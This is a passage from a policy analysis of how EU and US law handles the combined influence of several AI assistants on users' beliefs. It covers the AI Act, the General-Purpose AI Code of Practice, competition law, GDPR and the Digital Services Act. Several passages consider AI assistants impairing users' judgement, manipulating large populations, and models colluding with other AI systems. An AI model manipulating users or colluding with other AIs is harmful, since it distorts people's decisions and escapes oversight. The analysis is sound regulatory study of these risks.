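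The law is harder to apply when harm comes from many small influences. If ten assistants each impair a user's judgement slightly, perhaps none does so appreciably, even though together they lead the user to a ruinous decision. When discussing systems that exploit vulnerable people, the same recital mentions harms that accumulate over time, but not harms that accumulate across systems. It also states that it may not be possible to presume an intention to distort behaviour if the distortion results from outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control. A provider could argue that a competitor's advice is such a factor.

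The first condition excludes even more cases. Three assistants that retrain on their users' data can greatly change a population without deceiving anyone, in which case Article 5(1)(a) does not apply.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the systemic risks that those models may pose. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply, and those that don't follow it must show this by other means. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation here means using persuasion or deception to strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

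Each signatory makes this assessment for its own model, which several platforms may license. If the model pushed users of ten different apps towards the same opinion, the signatory's assessment should in principle cover all ten. The code therefore covers one important source of joint influence, though two assistants built on different models would still fall under separate assessments.

The code also asks signatories to consider a model's tendency to collude or come into conflict with other AI systems. This is useful for AI agents that deal with one another directly. But two assistants can influence the same user without communicating, so a model with no tendency to collude could still contribute to a large joint shift.

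The European AI Office, which enforces these rules, may evaluate models to investigate systemic risks. It could probably use this power to examine several models together, but the Act doesn't require it to add up their effects.

### The United States

The United States has no federal law comparable to either EU act. The Associated Press reported that on 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could confirm that all six companies have good controls even if no one has measured how their products together affect a person who uses them all.

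State laws also impose duties on individual developers. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. A risk is catastrophic under the act if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A slow change in users' opinions would not qualify, even if one assistant caused all of it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, likewise regulates developers individually.

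### What competition law allows firms to share

If providers tried to keep a joint account themselves, competition law would restrict what they could tell one another. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition. Exchanging commercially sensitive information can break this rule even if the firms never discuss prices. The risk is greatest for recent figures about individual firms and lower for old or aggregated ones. A joint account would need recent figures from each firm, such as how often its assistant advised a particular user this week and what effect the advice had. An independent body could collect these figures and return only a warning, much as the British gambling scheme does.

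An agreement to divide the joint limit would be harder to defend. Article 101 lists limiting production and sharing markets as examples of what it prohibits, and influence shares negotiated between competitors might look like either. Firms can claim an exemption if their agreement brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. Shares set by law would be safer, because firms generally don't infringe Article 101 when a law leaves them no choice.

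Regulators can order competitors to share data. Search Engine Journal reports that a July 2026 decision under the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest platforms, gives rivals access to Google's search data, and that chatbots with search functions can qualify. The shared data wouldn't provide a joint account of the assistants' influence, because Google must anonymise personal data before sharing them, so recipients can't recognise a user they have in common. Sharing the data might also make the assistants' influence more correlated, since several could learn from the behaviour of the same Google users.

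### What data protection law allows them to link

A joint account has to connect one person's use of different services. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), anyone who does this needs a legal basis and a specific purpose, and may use only the data that the purpose requires. Article 9 adds stricter conditions for data that reveal political opinions, religious beliefs or health. A record that two assistants had shifted someone's views on immigration by six points would reveal a political opinion. Keeping it would usually require the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

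The EU's Court of Justice considered this kind of linking in 2023, in a case between Meta and Germany's competition authority. Meta had linked data about people's activity on other sites and apps to their Facebook accounts. The court held that Meta's interest in financing Facebook through personalised advertising did not justify linking the data without users' consent. Protecting users is a better reason than advertising, but an industry body would still have to show that it couldn't achieve the same protection with less data.

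The law places fewer restrictions on records that users keep themselves. The GDPR does not apply to people who process data for purely personal purposes, so users may record everything their assistants tell them. The exemption doesn't cover a company that supplies the software and also processes the data. A device that stored the record locally and released only encrypted totals would reduce this problem, though it might not remove it.

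### Duties for each provider, or for the sum

The main advantage of placing duties on each provider is that everybody knows who is responsible. In May 2026, the Commission adopted its first decision against a firm for breaking the Digital Services Act's risk-assessment rules, finding that the online marketplace Temu had failed to diligently assess the risk of illegal products on its platform. The Commission didn't have to work out how many such products the same customers had bought elsewhere. If all marketplaces had shared one duty, each could have blamed the others.

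A provider also has the best evidence about its own service, because it holds the records and can vary its system and measure how users respond. Some of the civil society groups that the European Board for Digital Services consulted want providers to publish the results of such experiments. No provider has this access to a competitor's system, so a duty to assess joint effects would require evidence that a provider can't collect alone.

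The case against relying only on provider duties is that they make nobody responsible for the learners' combined effect. More careful assessments of the same kind would not reveal that a group like the four learners in the running example diverges. There is also some doubt about how carefully providers carry out their assessments. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* finds that the assessments published in November 2025 made no substantive progress in how platforms understand and address risks to elections and public debate.

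Financial regulators face a similar problem, since banks that each look sound can fail together. The European Systemic Risk Board monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, while other authorities supervise individual banks. The Board can issue warnings and recommendations but not binding orders. In July 2023 the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, recommended using ideas from finance in risk assessments under the Digital Services Act, as Agence Europe reported. It proposed that the firms involved think of a system as connected central and peripheral players.

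A similar arrangement for influence could keep every provider's duties in place and have one authority estimate the providers' combined influence. The European Board for Digital Services could start this work without a new law, because its yearly report may use evidence from outside the providers' assessments. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets approved researchers request data from very large services to study systemic risks. They could ask several services for data on the same question and recruit volunteers who agree to have their records linked. But the Board doesn't have to commission such a study, and the providers of smaller assistants that the volunteers also use wouldn't have to supply data.
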